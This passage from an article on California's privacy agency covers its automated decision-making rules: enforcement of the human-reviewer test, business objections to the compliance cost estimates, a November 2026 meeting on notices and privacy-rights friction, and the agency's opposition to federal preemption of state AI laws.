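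The wording of the final rules partly addresses Chintala's concern. A reviewer has to analyze the output and other relevant information, so a 1.2-second glance shouldn't count. Urban had used the same example to argue for such a test. Enforcement is the harder problem because a business decides for itself whether its reviewers meet the test. If it thinks they do, it sends no notice, and the people it turns down then have no particular reason to complain to the agency.

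Business groups objected that the draft still went too far. Ben Golombek of the California Chamber of Commerce told the board that the $3.5 billion cost estimate was too low and likened the expense to a massive tax increase. The Bay Area Council, which represents large employers, put compliance costs at more than $14 billion over ten years. Golombek also accused the agency of straying into general AI regulation ahead of the legislature and the governor, although he welcomed the discussion of behavioral advertising. Earlier that day, Urban had said that the agency had the authority to write the rules, that it didn't want to conflict with the state's other work on AI, and that most of the cost came from audits that the statute requires.

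### Since adoption

In November 2026 the board returned to the problem that privacy rights are of little use to people who can't understand a notice or find the right form. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) lists a session on notices, disclosures and privacy rights, followed the next day by staff recommendations for possible rules on notices and on "reducing friction" when people use their rights. Staff lawyers were scheduled to present the proposals. The meeting materials, listed on the agency's *November 5* (2026) page, include slides by four outside speakers and none by Urban. These documents attribute no opinion on the proposals to her.

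The same caution applies to federal preemption, in which Congress would override state laws. Kemp told the board in July 2025 that the agency had been among the first government bodies to oppose a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Smalley reports that it lobbied against preemption while Kemp was director. That is the agency's position as Kemp described it. Urban said at the July meeting that California often helps other states by leading, but she was talking about its system for deleting data held by data brokers.
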